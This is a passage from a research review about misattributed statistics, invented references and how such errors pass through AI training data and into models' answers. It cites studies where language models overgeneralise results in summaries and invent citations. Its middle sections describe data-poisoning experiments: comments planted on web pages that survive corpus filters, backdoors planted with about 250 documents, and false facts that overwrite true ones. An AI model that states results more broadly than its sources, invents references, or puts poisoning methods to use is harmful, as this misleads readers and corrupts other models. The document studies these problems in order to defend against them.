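### Summaries that claim too much

A model can also cite the right paper but report its result too broadly by leaving out the conditions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the ten models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when asked to be accurate.

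People who summarise science also overgeneralise, so the researchers compared the models' summaries with human ones. The odds ratio was 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong, because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the models, which is a probability of 55%, less than three times the human rate. The models still did much worse, but a writer who copies the abstract's wording will exaggerate the difference.

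All the models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Zhang's results suggest that newer models may be more careful when they have to quote. Of 645 claims by Claude Opus 5 with a genuine quote, 9 mainly widened the group of patients the source described, and 40 mainly strengthened a recommendation. However, answering a question from a guideline is a different task from summarising a study, and each claim got only one label, even if it had several faults.

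Asking for caution does not always prevent the problem. Al Kalbani and colleagues instructed their tools not to call anything a consensus unless the papers demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still reported "absolute consensus" on one point.

### Are people more accurate?

Onweller's failure rates of 23% to 61% are not directly comparable to the 16.9% of quotations that are wrong in medical papers. The medical figure comes from people who could read the whole source and looked for support in it, and some of them accepted loose support. Onweller used a language model that counted uncertain cases as failures. The texts also differ, because medical authors write about their own field and reviewers read the result, while the agents answered questions on many subjects using whatever they found on the web.

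Suppose the AI-written reports were as accurate as medical papers, with 83.1% of claims supported, and the judge never passed an unsupported claim. To produce the 54% reported for Claude Opus 4.6, the judge would have to reject roughly 35% of the supported claims. For Claude Opus 4.5, with 77%, it would have to reject only about 8%. Strict rules could easily explain the gap for Opus 4.5, but they could explain the gap for Opus 4.6 only if the judge was wrong very often, so most of the models in that study probably did worse than medical authors.

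The comparison with human writing is a little fairer when it counts only references that don't support the claim at all. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, checked whether real papers supported the claims that cited them. One AI judge found that 15.9% of these references were to the wrong paper, and another found 10.6%. The corresponding human figure is 8.0%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, though, so they would have missed any support in the body of a paper. No study appears to have given the same raters a mixture of human and AI-written reports without telling them which was which.

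## What false statements in training data do to a model

A language model can pass on a misattributed statistic without searching the web or citing anything, if the statistic was in the text that the model learned from. The argument that this happens has four premises:

1. The web text that developers use for training contains misattributed statistics.
2. Developers' filters select text for its form and quality, not its truth.
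3. Training does not remove an error that many texts repeat consistently.
4. The model then repeats the error to its users.

Nobody appears to have followed one statistic through all four steps. Researchers have tested the steps separately, mostly with small models and falsehoods they planted themselves.

### Web text and the errors in it

Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been building since 2008. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3. The archive holds over 9.5 petabytes, but its staff stress that it contains neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Developers usually add smaller collections, such as Wikipedia, arXiv papers and books. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI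 also run their own crawlers, so publicly available corpora are only a rough guide to what the best-known models were trained on.

Pretraining corpora almost certainly contain misattributed statistics. A corpus that includes medical journal articles also includes their quotation errors, and the news articles that gave 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request are ordinary web pages. But no study appears to have counted how many of them a pretraining corpus contains. A random sample would be enough for a rough estimate, as in the medical studies, but the work would be harder because many web pages give no source for their numbers.

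Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how many documents in three open corpora (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama) support each of 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they searched for documents that contained both of its keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". GPT-4o then sorted up to 100 documents in which the keywords were close together by whether they supported the claim. By this estimate, about 46,000 documents in Dolma support the claim that vaccines cause autism, or 31% of those that take a side. For the claim that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer, the share is 61%.

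The count covers false claims rather than misattributed numbers, and percentages from so few documents are imprecise. Still, it shows that even after developers filter a corpus, it can contain more documents that support a debunked claim than oppose it.

### What the filters remove

To make a corpus, developers first extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus and other clutter. They then use simple rules to filter the documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes rules that delete documents that are very short or very long, have too few letters and digits, or repeat themselves a lot. The rules removed 76% of the pool, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a similar set of rules left 13% of a sample from Common Crawl.

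Developers also remove duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models that run on a user's own device, describes deleting exact copies and then texts whose computed summaries of meaning were nearly identical. This removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several source collections came from Common Crawl and overlapped. This step may leave only one copy of a news agency story printed by 50 websites, but it will probably keep 50 different articles by different journalists that each mention "ten times a Google search".

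Many developers then use a quality classifier, a small program that scores how closely a page resembles a reference collection of good text. For the well-known corpus Pile-CC, that collection was the text of web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Baack repeats a warning that strict filtering like this can favour documents "superficially resembling the high quality data". *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad text in bulk, not for picking out the best. *MobileLLM-R2* trained no new quality classifier and instead scored texts by their estimated effect on the abilities its developers wanted the model to have. None of these steps checks a number against its source.

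Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether planted text gets through. They worked on saved copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and replaced readers' comments with short questions and answers of their own. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. Someone who tried to comment on every page in Common Crawl would therefore get a text from 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, of them into the corpus. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

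With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. This is unsurprising because the filters score whole documents, and a planted comment of about 38 words hardly changes a long page. A wrong number changes a well-written article even less.

Quality filters may still remove some falsehoods indirectly. Jia and colleagues found that support for the disputed medical claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. A classifier trained on Wikipedia would probably give some of these a low score. The classifier would help less with misattributed statistics, because many of them appear in journals, institutes' reports and major newspapers.

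Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on planted text, rewriting removed most of the signal from strange strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense. But it preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change what a model says about a subject, so rewriting is less reliable at removing false content than at cleaning up language.

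### Random errors and one false rule

Whether training removes an error seems to depend on whether the wrong versions are consistent with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, each wrong solution had its own random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Correct and wrong solutions looked alike, so the two corpora differed only in the pattern of the errors.

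Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The sum includes every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 for random errors. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the rest equally among the 12 errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer wins every comparison and the model scores 100%, even though it is as likely to be wrong as right.

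| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability against random errors but had no advantage over one consistent false rule. The 48.8% is slightly under half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and the models assign more probability to shorter texts. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%. The models in the last row had a somewhat different architecture, and Krestnikov tested them on problems absent from their training text.

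Small models assign considerable probability to answers that never appeared in training, so the low scores of the smallest models do not mean that they favoured errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters, trained without any false rule, still assigned only 64.1% of the probability to correct answers.

One explanation is that a model can learn a consistent false rule in the same way as a correct method, but has to memorise each random error separately. Krestnikov originally also argued that training works more strongly against a false system the more information it takes to describe. Two experiments designed to show this failed once he used the stricter measure, and he withdrew the claim. In an exception to the main result, a false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem, and correct solutions held 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested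 explanation for this.

### From mathematics to a copied number

A widely copied error in a statistic resembles the consistent false rule in that the copies are wrong in the same way. If 200 writers copy the same mistake from one another, it appears 200 times in the training data. The correct figure would be easy to learn if each writer had miscopied it differently, because each wrong version would appear only once.

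The wrong version may also be more common than the correct one. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. For comparison, about 81% of articles citing the 1980 letter on addiction did not mention that its patients were in hospital.

However, a model could learn the false rule from thousands of problems, whereas it can only memorise an isolated statistic such as 2.9 Wh. Another of Krestnikov's experiments is somewhat closer to the case of a statistic. He consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs assigned higher probability to the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

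Correct and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem also contradict each other, but a claim that has lost a condition does not always contradict the original. A model can learn both that addiction was rare among certain hospital patients and that "addiction is rare", and produce whichever fits the question. On the web, accurate and inaccurate versions also often differ in style or come from different kinds of publication, which may help a model tell them apart. Krestnikov deliberately removed such clues.

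The largest of these models had about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about the leading commercial models, which are far larger. His experiments support only the conclusion that learning to predict text does not by itself remove an error that the texts repeat consistently. They don't show how often a large model will give the wrong figure after its developers have trained it further.

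Jia and colleagues provide some evidence from models trained on real web text. They asked four general-purpose models about the 12 medical claims. When the question was whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10% of answers supported it. When the question took the claim for granted, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% did.

The claims that fluoride causes cancer and that magnet therapy treats arthritis had the highest shares of supporting documents, and none of the three models with open corpora denied either one. For the two models examined more closely, the share of documents supporting a claim predicted the answers better than the number of documents did. This fits Krestnikov's result on frequency, but 12 claims are too few to rule out other explanations, and the models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier.

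### How much false text it takes

Developers also update existing models by continuing to train them on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied whether false text can replace facts a model has already learned. They continued training four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. In some of the texts, a plausible wrong answer (Marseille) replaced the right one.

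When 10% of the texts were false, the models favoured the wrong answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50%, the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%. The abstract reports the figure of over 55% for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but the models did not reach it at 50%. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%, so size gave no protection. Models often favoured the right answer for a long stretch of training and then quickly switched to the wrong one.

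The fairly low rate at 50% suggests that earlier training helped the models resist the false text. But the new text was entirely about the tested facts, while a real update would also contain vast amounts of unrelated text. The study is therefore stronger evidence that false text can overwrite a fact than that this happens often.

According to Graf and colleagues, Souly and others showed that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model, regardless of the size of the model or its corpus. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. This finding does not establish that 250 web pages are enough to teach a model a false statistic. A trigger phrase can be one that appears nowhere else, so no other text contradicts what the model learns from the 250 documents, whereas thousands of accurate pages may contradict a false statistic.

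Graf and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary claim. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added passages that favoured one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. At the smallest dose, the passages made up 0.001% of the tokens, which for the largest model is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. That model favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without the passages. A dose 100 times as large raised this only to 71.5%.

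Most of the effect disappeared when the team trained the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. This training contained nothing about the companies. Afterwards, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 53.6% of comparisons after the small dose and 54.0% after the large one, compared with 51.3% for a model that wasn't trained on the passages. Nobody seems to have tested whether a specific number fades the same way a vague preference does.

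### The bushfire posts

*Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a real misattributed statistic. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, the New South Wales police reported on 6 January 2020 that they had taken legal action against 183 people since early November. The offences were of several kinds, and some people had only received cautions. The police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts presented the total as a count of arrests for arson, with claims such as "183 arsonists were arrested" and "over 180 arrests for arson".

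Tian and Rizoiu continued training a small model on one of three sets of text: the misleading posts, corrected versions of the same posts, or neutral background text. (They identify the model as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) The posts supplied 100 passages and 1.76% of the tokens. All three sets also included accurate passages that used the number 183 for the broader legal action, so a model could not link 183 to arson merely because it had seen the number nowhere else. They trained three models on each set and gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

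In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson. The count was 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. Two people who did not know which model had written each answer agreed on whether each one made the assertion. Thirteen of the 15 assertions were in answers to requests that had not mentioned arson. The count for each of the three models trained on the misleading posts ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers.

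Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. Searching the models' answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

Training on the corrected posts did not make the models accurate either. Half of their answers (18 of 36) gave the wrong number of people charged over deliberately lit fires, often 14 instead of 24, though the models had mostly learned the right legal category.

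Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently, to separate their effects. They trained three models on each combination and collected 12 answers.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
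| 183 people, charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Background text only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The wording of the passages led the model to make the false claim about arrests, even when the passages gave the correct number. Passages with the wrong number led the model to repeat it, even when they described the charges correctly. A second set of 36 answers for each combination of wording and number showed the same pattern, although 183 appeared in only 4 of 36. After training on accurate passages, only 1 of 12 answers gave the complete correct account.

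These results matter here because a misattributed statistic often keeps the original number but misstates what it counts. A model may then retain the wrong description without the number, which makes the error harder to recognise.

The experiment covers one story and one small model, and it shows what that model can do shortly after a concentrated dose of false text. The posts' share of the tokens was almost 18 times the highest share that Graf and colleagues used, and the model had no instruction training afterward. A large model that saw the same posts among trillions of other tokens might not repeat them at all.

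### What correction repaired

The bushfire study compares models trained on false posts with models trained on corrected ones. Tian and Rizoiu used a separate experiment, a guessing game about capital cities, to study whether accurate text can repair a model that has already learned false claims.

The researchers first taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. The game then showed the model eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fit the answers. The researchers also asked each model for the capital directly and compared the probabilities it gave to the true and false capitals.

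The two tests often gave different results. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models favoured the false capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 3–21% of the time, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. Direct comparisons can therefore overstate how much a falsehood affects a model's other answers.

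The team tried to repair some of the models by training them further. Training on other text without the false statements did not help. In one study, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements worked much better on direct questions, where the models went back to favouring the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons.

The results in the game depended on whether the false statements had first replaced the true ones in the training text or appeared alongside them. When they had replaced the true ones, the corrected models found the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random (12.5%). The corrected models still scored 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

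The milder result from the mixed case is probably the better guide, because false and accurate versions of a statistic usually exist side by side on the web. Even in the worse case, the models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not simply retained it. Most of their other choices were unrelated cities, because their yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The test involved three runs of a small model.

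Accurate information in the prompt helped the bushfire models more directly. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the police's legal categories in four more prompts, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed that there had been arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### A nonsense phrase in papers and models

Text written by a model can end up on the web and in the training data of later models. The best-documented example of an error found in both papers and models is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised these two-column papers read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right.

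The phrase next appeared in papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, this time probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in one paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports this explanation.

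A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022 in a paper that Springer Nature later retracted. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. When the phrase appeared in an Elsevier journal, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models extracts from the 1950s papers and let them continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team compared what is publicly known about the models' training text and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

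This is good evidence that the error passed from the web into several models, but weaker evidence that the models passed it on to scientists. The team took its prompts from the pages that contain the scanning error, so the results don't show how often a model would use the phrase when helping someone write a new paper. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3 did in 2020. Some of the later papers may have copied the phrase from earlier ones, since Retraction Watch describes it as a possible sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* goes too far in reporting that the team had "seemingly proven" the theory that researchers got the phrase from language models.

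The phrase was also unusually easy to trace because it is so odd, whereas a misattributed statistic has no such distinctive wording. As Freethink points out, researchers can use this method only on errors they already know about. Even for this phrase, a simple filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

Developers sometimes deliberately include model output in training data. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) examined 40 answers from the synthetic data used in one small project and found that 11 contained a clearly false claim, some of them made up. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 43%, and a single AI judge did the checking. Larger developers may check such text more carefully, but the example shows that errors can enter training data without appearing on a web page.

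References that models invent can end up in training data through scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues found such references in open-access papers. They point out that developers often train models on these papers, and they predict that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", but they did not test this. A reference that appears in one paper may be too rare for a model to memorise, but a model would be more likely to memorise one that many authors copy.

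Copying also makes an invented reference harder to detect, because Zhao and colleagues' method counts a title as real if several papers have cited it. Their estimate therefore leaves out some of the most widely copied invented references, which later models are also most likely to learn.

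## Which checks reduce the errors

Further training only partly repairs a model that has learned a false claim, so it is better to catch a misattributed statistic before publication. "Checking the reference" can mean checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether the number originated there, or whether the number is still current.

### Four checks and what they miss

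| Question | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | invented references | real sources that do not support the sentence |
| Does it support the sentence? | wrong numbers, unrelated sources, conditions that the writer dropped | conditions that the source itself had dropped |
| Did the number originate there? | secondary quotations, circular sourcing | mistakes in the original research |
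| Is the number still current? | outdated, revised or retracted figures | recent figures that were wrong from the start |

A false number can pass all four checks if the original source was wrong and the writer quoted it accurately.

Suppose a policy brief states, "According to a 2026 report by the Health Futures Institute, 62% of European hospitals rely on AI to read scans." The institute and figures are made up.

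1. Does the source exist? The checker searches for the report's title and finds it on the institute's website, so the reference passes.
2. Does it support the sentence? The report gives 62% as the share of Danish and Dutch hospitals that "had tried" AI for reading scans. The brief turned two countries into Europe and a trial into reliance, so the sentence fails.
3. Did the number originate there? The report credits a survey by a radiologists' association. The checker opens the survey and learns that it took place in 2023 and covered only hospitals with more than 300 beds. Of the 150 that replied, 93 had tried AI. The institute had left out the date and the size of the hospitals.
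4. Is the number still current? The association repeated the survey in 2025 with the same question, and 117 of 150 hospitals said yes, or 78%.

The brief should therefore say that in a 2025 survey, 78% of the large Danish and Dutch hospitals that replied had tried AI for reading scans. Software that only looks up references would not have flagged the original sentence. A reader who stopped after the second step would have fixed the countries and the verb, but still presented a 2023 figure for large hospitals as a recent figure for hospitals of all sizes.

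### What editors and authors can do

Researchers have studied technical editing more than any other check that people carry out. Technical editing is the work a journal does on an accepted article before publishing it, including checking its references. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* summarises 32 studies, only three of them randomised trials. More intensive editing was associated with fewer errors in references. In two studies, giving authors instructions was also associated with fewer errors in references. The summary does not specify whether these were citation errors or quotation errors. The review also shows why dates need checking, since its recommended citation gives the year 2021 but its searches for studies ended in June 2007.

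Baethge and Jergas also recommend that authors read the papers they cite, not just the abstracts, and put each reference directly after the claim it supports. They also suggest that editors and reviewers should check a few quotations in each manuscript, and that journals could ask authors for a written statement that their quotations are correct. Researchers have recommended several of these remedies for years while the error rate has stayed flat. This doesn't prove that the remedies fail, because few journals may have adopted them.

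A journal could also require authors to supply the passage that supports each claim. At least for human authors, the case for this rests on argument rather than evidence. The author would have to open the source to copy the passage, and an editor could then find it in seconds. For example, an author who had to copy the conclusion of Porter and Jick's letter beside the claim that addiction is rare could hardly have overlooked the condition that the claim leaves out. But a short extract can hide a condition that appears elsewhere in the source, as the letter's title did.

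Indirect evidence supports having a second person check the facts. The raters in quotation studies are second readers, and they find errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed. However, no study seems to have compared the published error rates of texts that had a fact-checker with those of similar texts that did not. Second readers also disagree, especially about minor errors.

Published corrections have a poor record, judging by the myth debunkings. Most authors who cited those debunkings used them to affirm the myth. A retraction at least puts a notice on the faulty work. The librarian Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because the publisher could not verify 25 of its 46 references. But Tay notes that other authors may have repeated a work's claims before it is retracted.

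Some researchers who write about AI risk check a handful of claims in a text before relying on it. Some also add notes to their own work explaining the basis for each claim and how closely they read the source. Neither habit appears to have been studied, but the chance that a spot check finds an error is easy to calculate. Suppose a report has 40 quotations and 7 are wrong, which is about the average rate in medical papers. A reader who checks five at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and a reader who checks ten has an 89% chance. Five checks are therefore a reasonable test of whether to trust the report, but they do little to correct it, because on average they find fewer than one of the seven errors.

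### Tools that look references up

Software can do most of the first check. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the title, authors and other details of each reference from a PDF. The tool first looks through references it has already verified, then searches the web and has a language model compare the results with the reference. If they don't match, it searches Google Scholar, which is slower.

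In a test on 3,356 references from real papers, CiteAudit caught all 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 genuine ones. The faulty references included real works with the wrong authors or venue as well as invented works.

General-purpose models did much worse on the same references. The share of genuine ones they wrongly flagged ranged from 14% for Gemini 3 Pro to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5.2. GPTZero's commercial detector wrongly flagged 47%. All four systems caught between 72% and 78% of the faulty references. The three general-purpose models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

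Untidy formatting may explain many of the false alarms. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues took clean records from bibliographic databases and altered some of them to create faulty references. GPT-5.2 did not flag any of the 3,586 genuine references. They argue that the artificial test resembles real papers because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, almost half of which GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged in real papers.

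Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five other tools, none of which they had developed. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33. The problems again included wrong details and works they could not find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
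| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the genuine references. Badalova and Mayr attribute these errors to badly extracted text, incomplete records and gaps in the databases, and conclude that a person should check every flag. The sample is too small to rank the tools, especially because 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Some of the tools also have a narrow purpose. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one language-processing conference, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mainly cover computing and physics.

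Looking up official records is more clearly useful for correcting citation details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with web search on 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries they wrote in BibTeX, a common file format for references, were fully correct. The share rose to 78.3% when software fetched the official records and the models revised their entries to match. This method introduced errors into correct details less often (0.8%) than having the models search and revise in a single step (4.8%). The experiment measured only citation errors, not whether papers support the claims attributed to them.

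According to Tay, 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they copy and paste BibTeX entries without checking them.

### Why most flags are wrong

A tool that classifies 97% of references correctly can still be too unreliable to reject papers automatically. When invented references are rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

An estimated 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were invented in August 2025. At that rate, 100,000 references would include 390 invented ones and 99,610 genuine ones. A tool that catches 97% of invented references and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones would flag 378 invented references and 2,988 genuine ones. Only about one in nine of its flags would be right.

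In general, if p is the share of references that are invented, c the share of these that the tool catches, and f the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p)).

The same tool would look much better in a collection with more errors:

| Collection | Share with errors | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv references, August 2025 | 0.39% | 11% |
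| SSRN references, August 2025 | 1.91% | 39% |
| CiteAudit's test on real papers | 13.9% | 84% |

This is why a tool's precision in a test, meaning the share of its flags that are right, is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary papers. CiteAudit's precision in the test was 82%. With the same error rates, only about one flag in ten would be right at arXiv's rate of invented references. With RefChecker's results from the smaller test, about one in 130 would be right, although those results include wrong details as well as invented works.

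Tay found an extreme case when running 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service. The seven references that the service marked as particularly suspicious were all real works, mostly with a missing identifier or a title from another version of the paper.

A tool with many false alarms can still save a lot of work. In the arXiv example, a person would look up 3,366 references instead of 100,000 and would find 97% of the invented ones. Only 12 invented references would remain among the 96,634 that the tool did not flag. Running a second tool on the flagged references would help less than expected, because many tools search the same databases and tend to miss the same obscure works.

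False alarms are much less of a problem for software that checks whether a source supports a claim, because quotation errors are far more common than invented references. Suppose such a tool caught 80% of quotation errors and wrongly flagged 20% of correct quotations. At the medical quotation error rate of 16.9%, 45% of its flags would be right. The tool would be much less accurate than the one in the arXiv example, but its flags would be about four times as likely to be right.

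Researchers are developing tools of this kind. In *QOTD*, Schneider (2025) describes work with Sarol and others on using large language models to detect quotation errors in medical papers. Sarol presented this work at the 2025 Peer Review Congress. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which reads the full text of a source and classifies a claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. The accuracy of such tools is hard to measure because people often disagree about the right answer. The annotators of Sarol's biomedical dataset did, so a model that disagrees with their labels is not always wrong.

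### Bans and rejections

Some archives and conferences now punish authors for invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that moderators and journals had been catching only a fraction of these references.

arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, explained that authors would face a one-year ban if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Invented references count as such evidence, and so do leftover remarks from a chatbot. Using AI is still allowed. After the ban, an author can post a paper only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. According to Analytics Insight, a single offence is enough, but a moderator has to flag the problem and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

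The ban was one of several new restrictions. Gault (2026) reports that in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv's volunteer moderators could not keep up.

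Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts about whether arXiv can police the rule. The base-rate problem gives some reason for these doubts. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that papers posted in August 2025 contained about 860,000 references. A tool that wrongly flagged 3% of genuine references would have given moderators nearly 26,000 false alarms that month and about 3,250 correct flags. arXiv could still deter authors by punishing the cases that moderators notice. No audit covering the months since May appears to be available, so it is unknown whether the ban has reduced invented references.

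Conferences have fewer papers to check and have acted on a larger scale. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references. ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Its organisers ran an automated check on the final versions, and then senior organisers looked at every flagged reference to confirm that the work did not exist. This second check is sensible because many flags are wrong. ACL updated its statement to say that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

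### Objections to the penalties

Critics often complain that the rules punish honest mistakes. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a vocal minority of academics who think authors should be able to use AI without being penalised for its inventions. This is hard to defend as a general principle, because an invented reference shows that the authors did not read the work they cited. But a one-year ban is severe for a single invented reference in a long list, particularly for co-authors who had no part in compiling it. FlowingData (2026) quotes arXiv's code of conduct, under which "each author takes full responsibility" for everything in a paper.

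It is also hard to tell where an invented reference came from. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold for suspension as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". But an author may have copied the reference from another paper or a false Google Scholar entry without using a language model. The reference would look the same if a model had written it, so the appeal process matters. ACL avoids this problem because its rule covers invented references whether a person or a model wrote them.

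A more serious weakness is that the penalties enforce only the first of the four checks. If quotations in arXiv papers are as unreliable as those in medical journals, about 8% of them have no support in the source, whereas 0.39% of references are invented. Authors could avoid the penalty by replacing an invented reference with a real but unread paper on the same subject. Their reference list would then pass every automated check, but the claim would be no better supported and the error would be much harder to find. The rules give authors a reason to do this, though nobody has shown that they do.

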